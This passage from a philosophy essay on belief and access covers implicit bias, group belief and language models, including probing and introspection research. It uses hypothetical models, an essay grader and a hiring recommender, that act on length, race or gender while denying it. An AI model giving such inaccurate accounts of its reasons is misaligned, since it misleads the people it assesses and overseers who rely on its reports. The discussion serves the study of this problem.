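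Crane and Farkas may be going too far, however. Gregg and his colleagues created a single preference and measured it, which would be surprising if our dispositions were always as tangled as Sally's feelings about cows. Crane and Farkas can reply that some models fit very well, and they do allow that people sometimes simply find out what they believe. But then some parts of the unconscious mind are separate enough for us to ask whether they are beliefs, and the knight habit in version B might be one of them.

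### A bias that Juliet could never notice

To test the accessibility condition, we have to change Juliet's case. Suppose she still reacts as before but could never discover her bias. Whenever she sees her grading figures, she misreads them, and when colleagues raise the subject, she thinks they mean somebody else. She does this because of how her mind is built, not to protect herself from a painful truth. The views then differ on how to classify her bias.

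| View | Is the unnoticeable bias a belief? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief follows judgment | No | She never judges that its content is true |
| In-between belief | Partly, at most | How many of the usual dispositions she has |
| Alief | No | Whether it is an automatic, associative response |
| Patchy endorsement | No, if it responds patchily | How widely it responds to her other mental states |
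| Unconscious belief | It may well be | Whether it responds to reasons and takes part in inference |
| One body of dispositions | It may not be a separate state | Which description of her makes most sense of what she does |

Only the first view makes access to judgment decisive. It matters somewhat for Schwitzgebel, because a tendency to affirm something is one of the dispositions that go with believing it. He mentions unconscious belief as one case in which a person has some of these dispositions but not others. The other views can classify Juliet's bias without considering whether she could notice it. Levy and Mandelbaum disagree about whether such states are beliefs, but both ask how her bias interacts with the rest of her mind, which an experimenter can study without relying on her to notice it.

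### Habit and responsibility

People also care whether Juliet's bias is a belief because they want to know whether to blame her for it. We hold people at least partly responsible for their beliefs, perhaps because they can change them. Moran's theory makes sense of that. As Webber explains it, Moran thinks a person has authority about her own beliefs because she can make up her mind. When she considers whether her sister is honest and concludes that she is, she normally comes to believe it. She can report this belief without observing herself because she has just settled the question. Someone who could learn her own beliefs only by watching what she did could not treat her mind as her own to make up.

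Moran treats the case of the woman in psychoanalysis as an exception in which something has gone wrong. She concludes that her sibling did not betray her, but her old belief remains. He deals separately with "brute" desires such as hunger and lust, which often persist however we reason. He compares them to intruders that a person has to respond to.

Webber objects that healthy people also have desires that began with reasoning and no longer respond to it. For example, a student decides to become an academic and makes large and small sacrifices for it over many years. She then learns how scarce the jobs are and sensibly chooses another career. Later she envies a friend who stayed, though she still thinks she was right to leave. Her old desire has become a habit. It is not brute, since she reasoned her way into it, and it is not a malfunction. On the theory of personality that Webber adopts,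 each use of a connection between two mental states strengthens it, so one piece of reasoning cannot undo the effect of years of use.

He supports this with an experiment in which people stated their attitude to Greenpeace and, a week later, had a chance to give it money. What they had said predicted their choice only if their attitude was strong. People with weak attitudes tended to describe them afterwards to fit what they had just done. Webber concludes that a judgment does not create a lasting attitude by itself, and that a contrary judgment does not simply remove one we already have.

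Webber suggests, more tentatively, that the same is true of belief. In experiments, people who have just glimpsed a black face identify guns faster than people who have glimpsed a white one, and when they have to hurry, they more often mistake other objects for guns. People who know the stereotype of black men as violent show a stronger bias, even if they reject the stereotype. Webber argues that this bias is a habituated belief that black men often carry guns. The belief reflects people's experience, including what they have seen in the media, and their reactions would make sense if it were true.

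These two features are not enough to show that the gun bias is a belief. The aversion of Evans's rat also reflects its experience, and the belief that the food is poisonous would make sense of its behaviour. Webber would also have to show that people use the gun bias for other purposes when their aims change, and a task that lasts less than a second is poorly suited to showing this. Juliet's bias is a better candidate, since it affects her hiring, conversations and grading. But Webber's point against Moran does not depend on either bias being a belief, because the case of desire already supports it.

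Habituation may also explain how an ordinary belief could escape notice without being repressed. Webber thinks that we may know our habituated beliefs by how often and how quickly they come to mind when we think something over. A claim we have heard many times tends to come to mind even when we have reason to reject it. But he adds that another habituated belief might cancel it before it does. Someone with two such beliefs might never find the weaker one by thinking about the subject, although it could still affect what she does when she is in a hurry.

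Levy thinks our moral intuitions are tied to the concepts of belief and desire, so they may mislead us about actions that come from other kinds of states. If Mandelbaum is right that biases are beliefs, we have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to judge Juliet as we would judge anyone else who acted on a racist belief. On Moran's description, the woman in psychoanalysis also has a belief, yet it would be unfair to blame her for not reconsidering it before anyone told her about it. Peirce's remark that we blame people only for what they could have controlled applies to both women, whether or not we call their states beliefs.

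If Juliet knows about her reactions, she can control much of what they lead to. She can ask for essays without names and write down what she wants in an office manager before she reads the applications. She ought to do this whether her bias is a belief, an alief or a preference for certain company. The classification matters more if she wants to get rid of the bias. Crane and Farkas think evidence and argument are the way to change a belief, whereas there may be little anyone else can do about a preference. A Juliet who could never notice her bias would have no reason of her own to take these precautions, but her department could still require everyone to grade essays without names.

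## Which dispositions of a group or a machine are its beliefs

Suppose Juliet's department does make everyone grade essays without seeing students' names. If a student asks why, the secretary might say, "The department thinks its teachers may be biased." People often attribute beliefs to departments, companies and governments in this way, and now also to language models. But a department may have no experiences apart from those of its members, and a language model may have none at all. If a belief has to be accessible, we need to know what would count as access for a group or a language model.

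### The committee's opinion

Sometimes "the department thinks" only means that most of its members think so. Philosophers who defend group belief usually mean more. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something even if every member personally believes the opposite. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can combine its members' attitudes into a single set that belongs to the group as a whole.

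This could happen on a hiring committee. Three professors have to decide whether a candidate is qualified, and by their rules she is qualified only if her research, teaching and references are all good. Each professor thinks she falls short on just one point, a different one in each case, so all three privately think she is unqualified. If they vote on the points separately, however, she passes each by two votes to one, and the committee concludes that she is qualified. It then recommends her to the dean, proposes a salary and defends the appointment when another candidate complains. The committee can use its conclusion for several purposes, so it seems to have minimal access to that conclusion.

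Overgaard and Salice deny that the committee has a belief, unless the committee itself can be conscious. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To believe something, one must take it to be true, or "endorse" it.
2. To endorse something, one must be disposed to judge consciously that it is so, given the right circumstances.
3. A group with no consciousness of its own has no such disposition.
4. So a group with no consciousness of its own has no beliefs.

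Hardly anyone would deny the first premise. To defend the second, Overgaard and Salice consider what else endorsement might be. It can't just be representing something as true, because people also do that when they assume something for the sake of argument. It can't be a readiness to draw conclusions, because people also draw conclusions from a hypothesis they are testing. They think it can't be a readiness to act either, and they borrow an example from William Alston to show this. A military commander who has no reliable information about the enemy assumes that they have taken a nearby hill and gives his orders accordingly. He acts just like someone who believes it, though he has no settled view of where the enemy is.

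They also find it nearly incoherent to suppose that someone could endorse a claim she is not disposed to judge true. She would have to be awake, alert and thinking clearly about the question, yet the claim would never seem true to her. They compare this to saying that a woman likes chili because a pleasure centre in her brain becomes active, although she never enjoys the taste.

The commander is a weaker example than he seems. He acts like a believer while his aim is to win this battle. But if a doctor asked whether it was safe to send an ambulance up the hill, he would say that he didn't know, whereas he would say no if he believed that the enemy was there. He would also send a scout to look if he could do so without losing anything, which a man who was sure of the answer wouldn't bother to do. So his assumption has a narrower use than a belief would have, and Evans's test distinguishes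 the two without reference to consciousness.

The same question applies to the committee. If it would tell another university that the candidate is qualified, and would rely on its finding when she applies for promotion, it comes closer to belief than the commander does. But perhaps anyone who asked would hear only the private doubts of whichever professor answered. The finding would then look more like an assumption the committee made to fill one job.

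Gilbert instead replies that group belief may be a different kind of belief, to which conditions drawn from individuals don't apply. Overgaard and Salice think this leads to a dilemma. Whatever features are enough for a group to have a belief should also be enough for a person to have one, unless someone can explain why the difference between them matters. A speaker's stored rules of grammar represent something and affect what the speaker thinks. If that is enough for a group to have a belief, then speakers believe the rules of grammar after all. If it isn't enough for speakers, it is unfair to hold groups to a lower standard.

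This is a good argument against setting a low standard for groups. But a defender of group belief could set a higher one, requiring that both groups and people be able to use a belief for many purposes and in many inferences. The committee's finding might meet this standard, while the stored rules would not. The defender would have to accept that people can believe things they are not disposed to judge true, as the chess player in version B perhaps does. Overgaard and Salice deny that this is possible, but that is the point in dispute.

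Overgaard and Salice argue that the members' conscious judgments don't count as the group's own, because the disposition has to belong to the owner of the belief. If a man had tiny people inside him who were aware of his stored rules of grammar, he still wouldn't believe the rules. And no professor on our committee judges that the candidate is qualified, so counting the members' judgments wouldn't make that the committee's belief anyway.

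### Would access consciousness be enough?

Defenders of group belief can also appeal to Block's distinction between the two senses of "conscious". The committee's finding is in its minutes, ready for use in its discussions and letters, which is at least close to access consciousness. List says group agents can certainly have access consciousness, though he offers an argument that they have no experiences. If a judgment needs only access consciousness to count as conscious, groups may be able to make conscious judgments, and the third premise fails.

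Overgaard and Salice first reply that access consciousness may be impossible without experience. The two might turn out to be the same thing, as water turned out to be H₂O. Or experience might underlie access, as the structure of a glass underlies its fragility. Even Block, who thinks that a particular state can involve access without experience, denies that a creature with no experiences could have access consciousness. He compares access consciousness to a parquet floor, which needs another floor beneath it.

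Overgaard and Salice admit that this reply rests on intuitions. It is also partly about how to use the word "consciousness". A defender of group belief can say that the committee's finding is available for reasoning and action, and leave open whether to call that a form of consciousness.

Overgaard and Salice's second reply is that a belief can be available without being accessed. Suppose Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole, and this content is ready for use throughout his mind. He may still not be thinking of penguins. Adding a second state with the same content doesn't explain access, because that state could also be ready for use without his thinking of penguins. Adding a state that represents his belief, rather than penguins, doesn't help either if that state is merely ready for use. So access requires something besides readiness, and they think the obvious candidate is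 experience.

But the difference between having a content ready and accessing it might be use rather than experience. Jack uses the content when he crosses the South Pole off a list of places for a holiday without penguins, and the committee uses its finding when it writes to the dean. Overgaard and Salice would say that use without experience isn't *conscious* access, which is true in their sense of "conscious". But they need to show that a believer must have conscious access, and Jack's case doesn't show that use isn't enough. They concede that they haven't proved that experience is the only option.

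Overgaard and Salice leave defenders of group belief one other option, which is to argue that groups have experiences of their own. Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Overgaard and Salice say that nothing in their paper counts against this idea, and that defenders of group belief might do better to accept it.

### A grader that favours long essays

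Language models also raise the question about experience, but unlike groups, they have no conscious members to complicate it. A language model is a network trained to predict how a text will continue. It turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers, each of which can update a word's list using information from the words before it. It uses the last list to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Its makers usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly.

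Suppose a university uses a language model to grade essays. When experienced examiners find two essays equally good, the model gives the longer one a higher mark. If someone asks whether length matters, it answers that only argument and evidence do, and its comments on the essays never mention length. Does the model believe that longer essays are better?

The case is invented, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) worry about a similar one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and gives its reasons. The model might rely on a candidate's race or gender but justify its recommendation on entirely different grounds, and nobody could tell from the justification alone.

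### Going by behaviour and experience

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that what a creature believes depends on how it is disposed to act, feel and think, not on how it is built. He imagines an alien, with a brain very different from ours, that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils, utters what seems to be a word of disgust, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. If some of our friends turned out to be built like the alien, and we had to say that they only "schmelieved" things, we would soon want a word for what they have in common with everyone else, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

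Schwitzgebel includes experiences in the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief, so he holds that a system with no experiences is at best an in-between case of a believer. He expects that people will want to talk about what machines believe long before they agree on whether any machine is conscious. He therefore introduces "belief\*", which requires only the right dispositions to behave and dispositions to reason that we can explain in terms of behaviour. Suppose a nursing robot left the pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. If the robot rolls to the drawer, tells a colleague that the pills are there, and starts a search when they are not, it had the false belief\* that they were in the drawer. He suspects that people will soon drop the asterisk and just say "belief".

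On Schwitzgebel's account, a language model with a belief\* should give the same answer whenever it is asked, and bring the claim up when it is relevant to another topic. It should rarely deny the claim or profess ignorance, and it should draw the obvious conclusions when they matter. This pattern should be fairly stable until new evidence appears. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that the models of that time had beliefs\* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but few about less familiar facts.

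By these standards, the essay grader comes closer to having the belief\* that length doesn't matter. It says so whenever someone asks and never contradicts it in words, and the only evidence against it is that its marks depend on length. Schwitzgebel's conditions for language models are nearly all about what they write, whereas he judges the robot partly by where it rolls. So the answer depends on whether we treat a mark as one more thing the grader writes or as something it does to a student. If marks count as actions, the grader is an in-between case, like Juliet.

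In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that the models we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by some suitable method, as that of a believer. Some philosophers think this is all there is to belief. Chalmers doesn't commit to that view, and uses the term "quasi-belief" so that people can discuss what a model will do without first settling whether it really believes anything. If a model is writing a program, for instance, it is useful to know whether it quasi-believes that the program is for Linux.

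Using the word "quasi-belief" doesn't settle which quasi-beliefs the grader has, though. It may quasi-believe that length is irrelevant but be bad at ignoring it, or it may quasi-believe that longer essays are better and quasi-want to seem fair. Both interpretations fit its marks and its answers equally well, so we would need to see more of its behaviour to choose between them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that some artificial systems have real beliefs whether or not they have experiences. They point out that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they could have experiences. We probably would say this about the aliens, but defenders of conscious access could reply that we would be assuming they were conscious.

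Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are mainly interested in language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. In the simulated town of Smallville, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for such an agent, to believe something is to have a sentence in its files that states it.

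This makes access unusually simple, because the program consults the file whenever the agent plans. If our grader were a language agent, its file might contain the sentence "Length does not matter" and no sentence in favour of long essays. By this standard, it would believe that length doesn't matter, and its preference for long essays would be a habit of the language model that reads the file. That habit would resemble Carroll's rules, which have to operate without being listed as premises.

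### Looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from existing theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause what the system does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have come about through something like natural selection, such as training. They argue that language models satisfy all five.

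One example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside the network whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

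A representation like this may well help produce the moves, but Othello-GPT uses it only to continue a list. It can't use the position to comfort the losing player or bet on the winner. This is one reason to require dispositions to act, as well as representations, for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the crucial question about language models is whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as serving goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not conclusive.

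Herrmann and Levinstein ask more specifically what an internal representation of truth would have to be like. Such a representation would mark a claim as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and the model would rely on the mark in working out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise they could not help to explain why the model does so well.
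- **Coherence:** the marks fit together. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a claim should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and job applicants. This lets researchers discover what a model believes on subjects where they don't already know.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks, in the way a believer relies on beliefs, to produce its output.

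As Herrmann and Levinstein say, accuracy and uniformity are partly for the researchers' benefit. A person can have many false beliefs, and even if her brain stored beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in quite different ways, we would not deny that she had both. Use, by contrast, concerns what the representation does for the system that has it, and it is the standard closest to minimal accessibility.

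Suppose researchers find such marks in the grader. Accuracy helps to establish that the marks stand for truth at all, but it doesn't help much with "longer essays are better", since people disagree about whether that is true. Coherence requires that if the grader marks this claim as true, it also marks "shorter essays are worse" as true and "length makes no difference" as false. Uniformity requires researchers to read these marks the same way they read the one on "Paris is in France".

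To check whether the model uses the claim "longer essays are better", they could change its mark on the claim from true to false and have it grade the essays again. If the long essays lose their advantage, the model was relying on the claim, and its denials look like deception or at least a serious failure to report what it believes. If the grades don't change, or if the model had marked the claim as false from the start, its preference for long essays has some other source.

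### What a probe can read and the network cannot use

Training a probe to read an essay's length from the network's internal numbers would be quicker, and the probe would very probably succeed. Its success alone would not show that the grader uses the length, let alone that the grader has beliefs about it.

A probe succeeds if it finds any reliable difference between the cases it has to tell apart. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, built by Azaria and Mitchell, that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. None of the test sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. So the probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences,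 rather than truth itself.

Even a probe that reads the right information may be reading something the network doesn't use. Later layers respond to only some of the patterns in the numbers, and changing a pattern they don't respond to will have no effect on what the model writes, however easily a probe can pick it out. The researchers trained the probe, and the network has no copy of it. A doctor can measure the iron in a patient's blood, but the patient can't use the result to plan her dinner until the doctor tells her.

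The philosopher Jacqueline Harding accordingly treats carrying information and being used as separate requirements on a representation. Researchers can test for use by interfering with the network. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends taking an umbrella out into the rain, rather than a newspaper or an apple. If it switches to the newspaper when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, its first answer relied on that representation.

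The network can also use information in only one process. The length of an essay might affect the mark but not the comments, the model's advice to students, or its answer when someone asks about length. The model would then be using length, but only in the way that a visual system uses binocular disparity. Changing the length would change the marks, but this would only confirm that length affects them. To show that the grader has minimal access to the claim that longer essays are better, researchers would have to find that it uses the same representation in many different tasks.

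### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, which they treat as a degree of belief, could predict how a model would respond to many different questions about the same case. They did this without looking inside the models.

The study tested nine models on three subjects. The first was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and the model was given the patient's details. The second was whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, is one. The model was given part of the game. The third was which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about each case.

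Three of the questions asked in different ways how likely something was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 came in matching sets. For example, the model had to decide whether to screen the patient under a rule to screen when the chance of disease was at least 20%, whether to screen him if missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person, and whether to accept a bet that would win four points if he had the disease and lose one if he didn't. Someone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three if the probability of disease is at least 20%.

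Smolin and Wilder let *z* stand for the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and assumed that for each decision *j*

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes to } j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). This means that the model becomes more likely to say yes as *z* goes up. It is as likely to say yes as no when *z* reaches a certain threshold, and a larger β makes the change around that threshold sharper. They estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

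This worked well for the most capable models. When a model had responded differently to two cases, the predictions usually put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for these models remained accurate on a subject or a way of framing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Using two numbers instead of one made almost no difference. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision about costs. This difference was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined closely.

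Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone, partly because we can't pay it to bet honestly. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour is better evidence of belief than Herrmann and Levinstein thought, at least for recent models. For the best of these models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power that all the other answers provided.

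The experiment is also a fairly good version of Evans's test. The questions change what counts as a good result, and a capable model's decisions change accordingly. But each question included the patient's details, so the model could have formed its opinion anew each time. The number *z* may describe the judgment a model tends to reach when given the facts, rather than a belief it already had. The same difficulty arose with the men who might have noticed the girl's pupils if Hess had asked them.

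In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers within a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so the models partly settled on their answers as they wrote. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one conversation from those of the underlying model. They stress that they tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

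If we tried their method on the grader, we would have to be careful about which belief we were testing. Sixteen questions about whether *this* essay is good might well reveal a single opinion of the essay, which the model could use to award a prize or choose a sample for next year's students. But the essay's length could have influenced that opinion even if the grader had no opinion about length. The grader would then have what Ramsey might have called a habit of forming particular beliefs about essays.

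To test the general claim, we would need decisions that depend on it. We could ask the model to advise a student on how to write the best essay she can, to guess which of two essays is better given only their lengths, or to set a word limit for a competition. If length doesn't affect its answers in these tasks, a single number for "longer essays are better" will be low and will fail to predict the marks. If its answers favour length in all of them, the number will be high and will fail to predict only the denial.

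### Where the three kinds of access disagree

We can now compare three graders, all of which give long essays higher marks. The first shows no other preference for length and denies that length matters. The second also favours length in its advice, its guesses and its word limits, but gives the same denial. The third favours length in all the same ways but, when asked, says that longer essays are better.

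| | Minimal access | Introspective access | Conscious access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring committee's finding | Yes, if it can use the finding beyond this one job | Doubtful, since it may have to look in its minutes | Only if a committee can have experiences |
| A grader that favours length only in its marks | No | No | No |
| A grader that favours length in many tasks but denies it | Yes | Apparently not | No, if its denials are sincere |
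| A grader that favours length in many tasks and admits it | Yes | Only if it can tell without inferring it from its own marks | Only if a language model can have experiences |

The second grading model is like the chess player who gives away her knights to let her nephew win. If minimal access is enough for belief, the model may well believe that longer essays are better, and its answer about length is false. If a belief must be open to introspection, the model has no such belief, though it advises, guesses and grades as if it did. Smithies, who holds that belief requires a disposition to make a conscious judgment, would agree that the model lacks this belief. But he would also say that a machine without experiences has no beliefs at all, even when it answers that Paris is in France.

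Requiring conscious access doesn't help the university classify its grader. If language models have no experiences, all three graders fail the requirement for the same reason, and we still need a way to distinguish a preference that only affects marks from one that also affects advice. The terms "belief\*" and "quasi-belief" let us draw that distinction while we remain unsure about experience.

The second grader's advice might come from a different source than its marks, so we can't simply say that it fails to notice its preference. The model may have read that teachers like long essays, for instance, and be relying on that, like the woman who concludes that Chomsky is mistaken because a linguist has told her about the rule. Researchers could check by removing the preference from its marking and seeing whether the advice changes too.

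The graders also differ from the chess player in how they could find out about their own habits. She discovered hers by going through the records of her games. Chalmers thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the underlying model or a particular piece of hardware. If the university starts a new conversation for each essay, each such entity grades only one. It still has the habit, since it would have given a longer version of the same essay a higher mark, but it has no other marks to compare with that one. To learn of the habit from marks, it would need the university to show it the records, and anyone else could learn just as much from them.

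## What language models can use and report of their own dispositions

A grader that starts a new conversation for each essay has no records of its marks to consult, but some models can describe their habits without records. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in a certain way, such as making risky choices, and then asked them about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that a model trained to take risks would call itself risk-seeking when asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, although its training examples only implied that description.

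This experiment tests whether the model can report its disposition. The chess player in version B can't say that she favours knights until she has counted her games, so the model seems to do better than she does. Lindsey describes two further experiments of this kind. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions by weighing several features of each option, with weights chosen at random. The models could then state these weights without being shown any of their choices. Wang and colleagues used a more restricted kind of training, which could only add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. A model that learned to take risks in this way could still describe itself as a risk-taker.

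### Where a correct self-description comes from

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on the state it describes, for instance by repeating what it has learned from text. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but may say so only because it was trained to. Similarly, a model that grades essays may say that only argument and evidence matter, repeating what people write about marking. If length doesn't affect its marks, the answer is true, but the model would have given the same answer if length did affect them.

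A model can also draw conclusions from its own outputs. If someone has tricked it into breaking its rules, it may infer this from the strange things it has already written. Anyone else who read the conversation could reach the same conclusion.

Neither explanation fits Plunkett's models well, since nobody had written about their random weights and they had no choices to read. But the models had learned from examples, and someone who reads a few hundred of a stranger's decisions can work out what the stranger cares about. Training may have given the models a similar conclusion as well as the habit. Suppose the chess player had studied her records ten years ago and forgotten everything except the conclusion that she favours knights. She could report it at once, and she would go on reporting it even if she had since dropped the habit.

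It helps to change a model's habit and see whether its description of the habit changes too. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did something like this in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. When they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. Song and colleagues objected, as Lindsey reports, that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most closely. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond this. A model might also predict its answer to a question by working out an answer, as a person can say how she would answer a riddle by solving it, without examining her habits of thought.

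Wang's result may point to some introspection, as Lindsey thinks, but the added pattern might just make risk more prominent in everything the model does, so that it picks the risky lottery and also produces the word "risk" when asked about itself. Lindsey gives a similar warning about a different case. If we stimulate the neurons that make a model produce the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything about its own state.

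Whether a model meets the minimal condition does not depend on how this dispute turns out. If a preference for risk guides a model's choices, advice and plans, the model can use that preference, wherever its description of itself comes from. Introspective access is harder to show, because the experiments on trained habits have not ruled out that models infer their habits from their own behaviour.

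### A word that was not in the conversation

Lindsey's own experiments avoid part of this problem, because he put the state into the model himself. To find the pattern for "dust", for instance, he recorded a model's internal activity when he asked it to talk about dust, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation, in which he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

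This is a test of introspection. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model answered coherently, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and detected the thought before mentioning the word. The last requirement excludes models that learn about the thought by reading their own answer. One model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. It had discovered the thought in the same way that the chess player discovered her habit, but more quickly.

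Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he used the best layer and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more inclined to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. To test whether the model might be claiming to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the injected word, he told it that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

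The model failed most of the time. In one trial with "ocean", a model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had affected what it wrote, but it could not report that effect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. These models are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can infer little about the newest models from their success rates.

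Even the successes may need only a fairly simple mechanism. Lindsey suggests that the model might have a mechanism that detects when its internal activity is unusual for the context. Such a mechanism would be poorly suited to finding habits. "Dust" is unusual in a conversation that has nothing to do with dust, but a grader's preference for long essays is present whenever it grades, so it would not be unusual. The injected patterns were also concepts, not beliefs. A model that detects "knight" in its activity has not yet reported what it believes about knights. Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect propositions, preferences or tendencies to behave in certain ways.

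He sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the dependence must not run through what the model has already written. The description must also come from a representation of the state, rather than from putting the state directly into words. He admits that he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition, which matters for introspective access.

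In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with an arbitrary word such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the answer, it was more likely to say that it had meant it and to give a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. So the model used its earlier activity to judge whether an answer was its own, without being asked to introspect, which makes this a test of use. But it made up the reason it gave, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they explained why they preferred the stockings on the right.

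Later work separates noticing a thought from naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and scores whether a model detects an injection, whether it also identifies the right concept, and whether it can identify the concept when it has to name one. The distinction also helps interpret a variant by Gurnee and colleagues in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, a claim to have detected an injected thought, and found that the most likely next word was "elephant". A representation of "elephant" was already active while the model read the question. When they injected a different concept at that stage, the model named it in most trials. If they were still writing the start of the answer, as they seem to have been, these trials show that the model could name a thought,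 but not that it had noticed one.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model can also fail to report how it does something it does well. Researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, adds 36 and 59. It estimates that the sum is near 92 and, at the same time, works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It then combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

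This tests whether the model can report how it adds, and the model fails. It gave the schoolbook method, which it could have learned from explanations written by people. Training on such explanations teaches a model how people describe addition, but not necessarily to add that way, and nothing in ordinary training makes its description match its method. We can't tell from one example in one model how often this happens, but Lindsey also mentions it as a case where a model's account of itself is wrong.

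A woman who adds 36 and 59 in her head may give the same explanation, and it may well be true, since she learned the steps one at a time and can remember carrying the 1. But if we ask how she got 15 from 6 and 9, she will probably say that she just knows it. Her access stops there, and the regress in Carroll's dialogue gives us a reason to expect it to stop somewhere. She can report the results of some steps, but not every habit that takes her from one to the next. If she had used the model's method, she might still have said that she carried the 1, just as people often explain their choices by citing plausible causes.

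The model is mistaken about the habit it used, not about the content. It could presumably report, if asked, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. It did not report that it had used this fact separately from a rough estimate. So the failure does not count against its believing that 36 plus 59 is 95, either on the minimal condition or on one that requires it to be able to report what it believes.

The model also uses the step from 6 and 9 to 5 in unexpected contexts, such as predicting times in a table of astronomical measurements and predicting that volume 36 of a certain journal came out in 1995. When researchers replaced the step with the corresponding one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Although the step operates in many contexts, it always serves the same purpose, supplying the last digit of a sum. Similarly, Evans's rat might avoid the same food in a cage, a field and a kitchen without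 being able to use its aversion for anything else.

### What a model is ready to put into words

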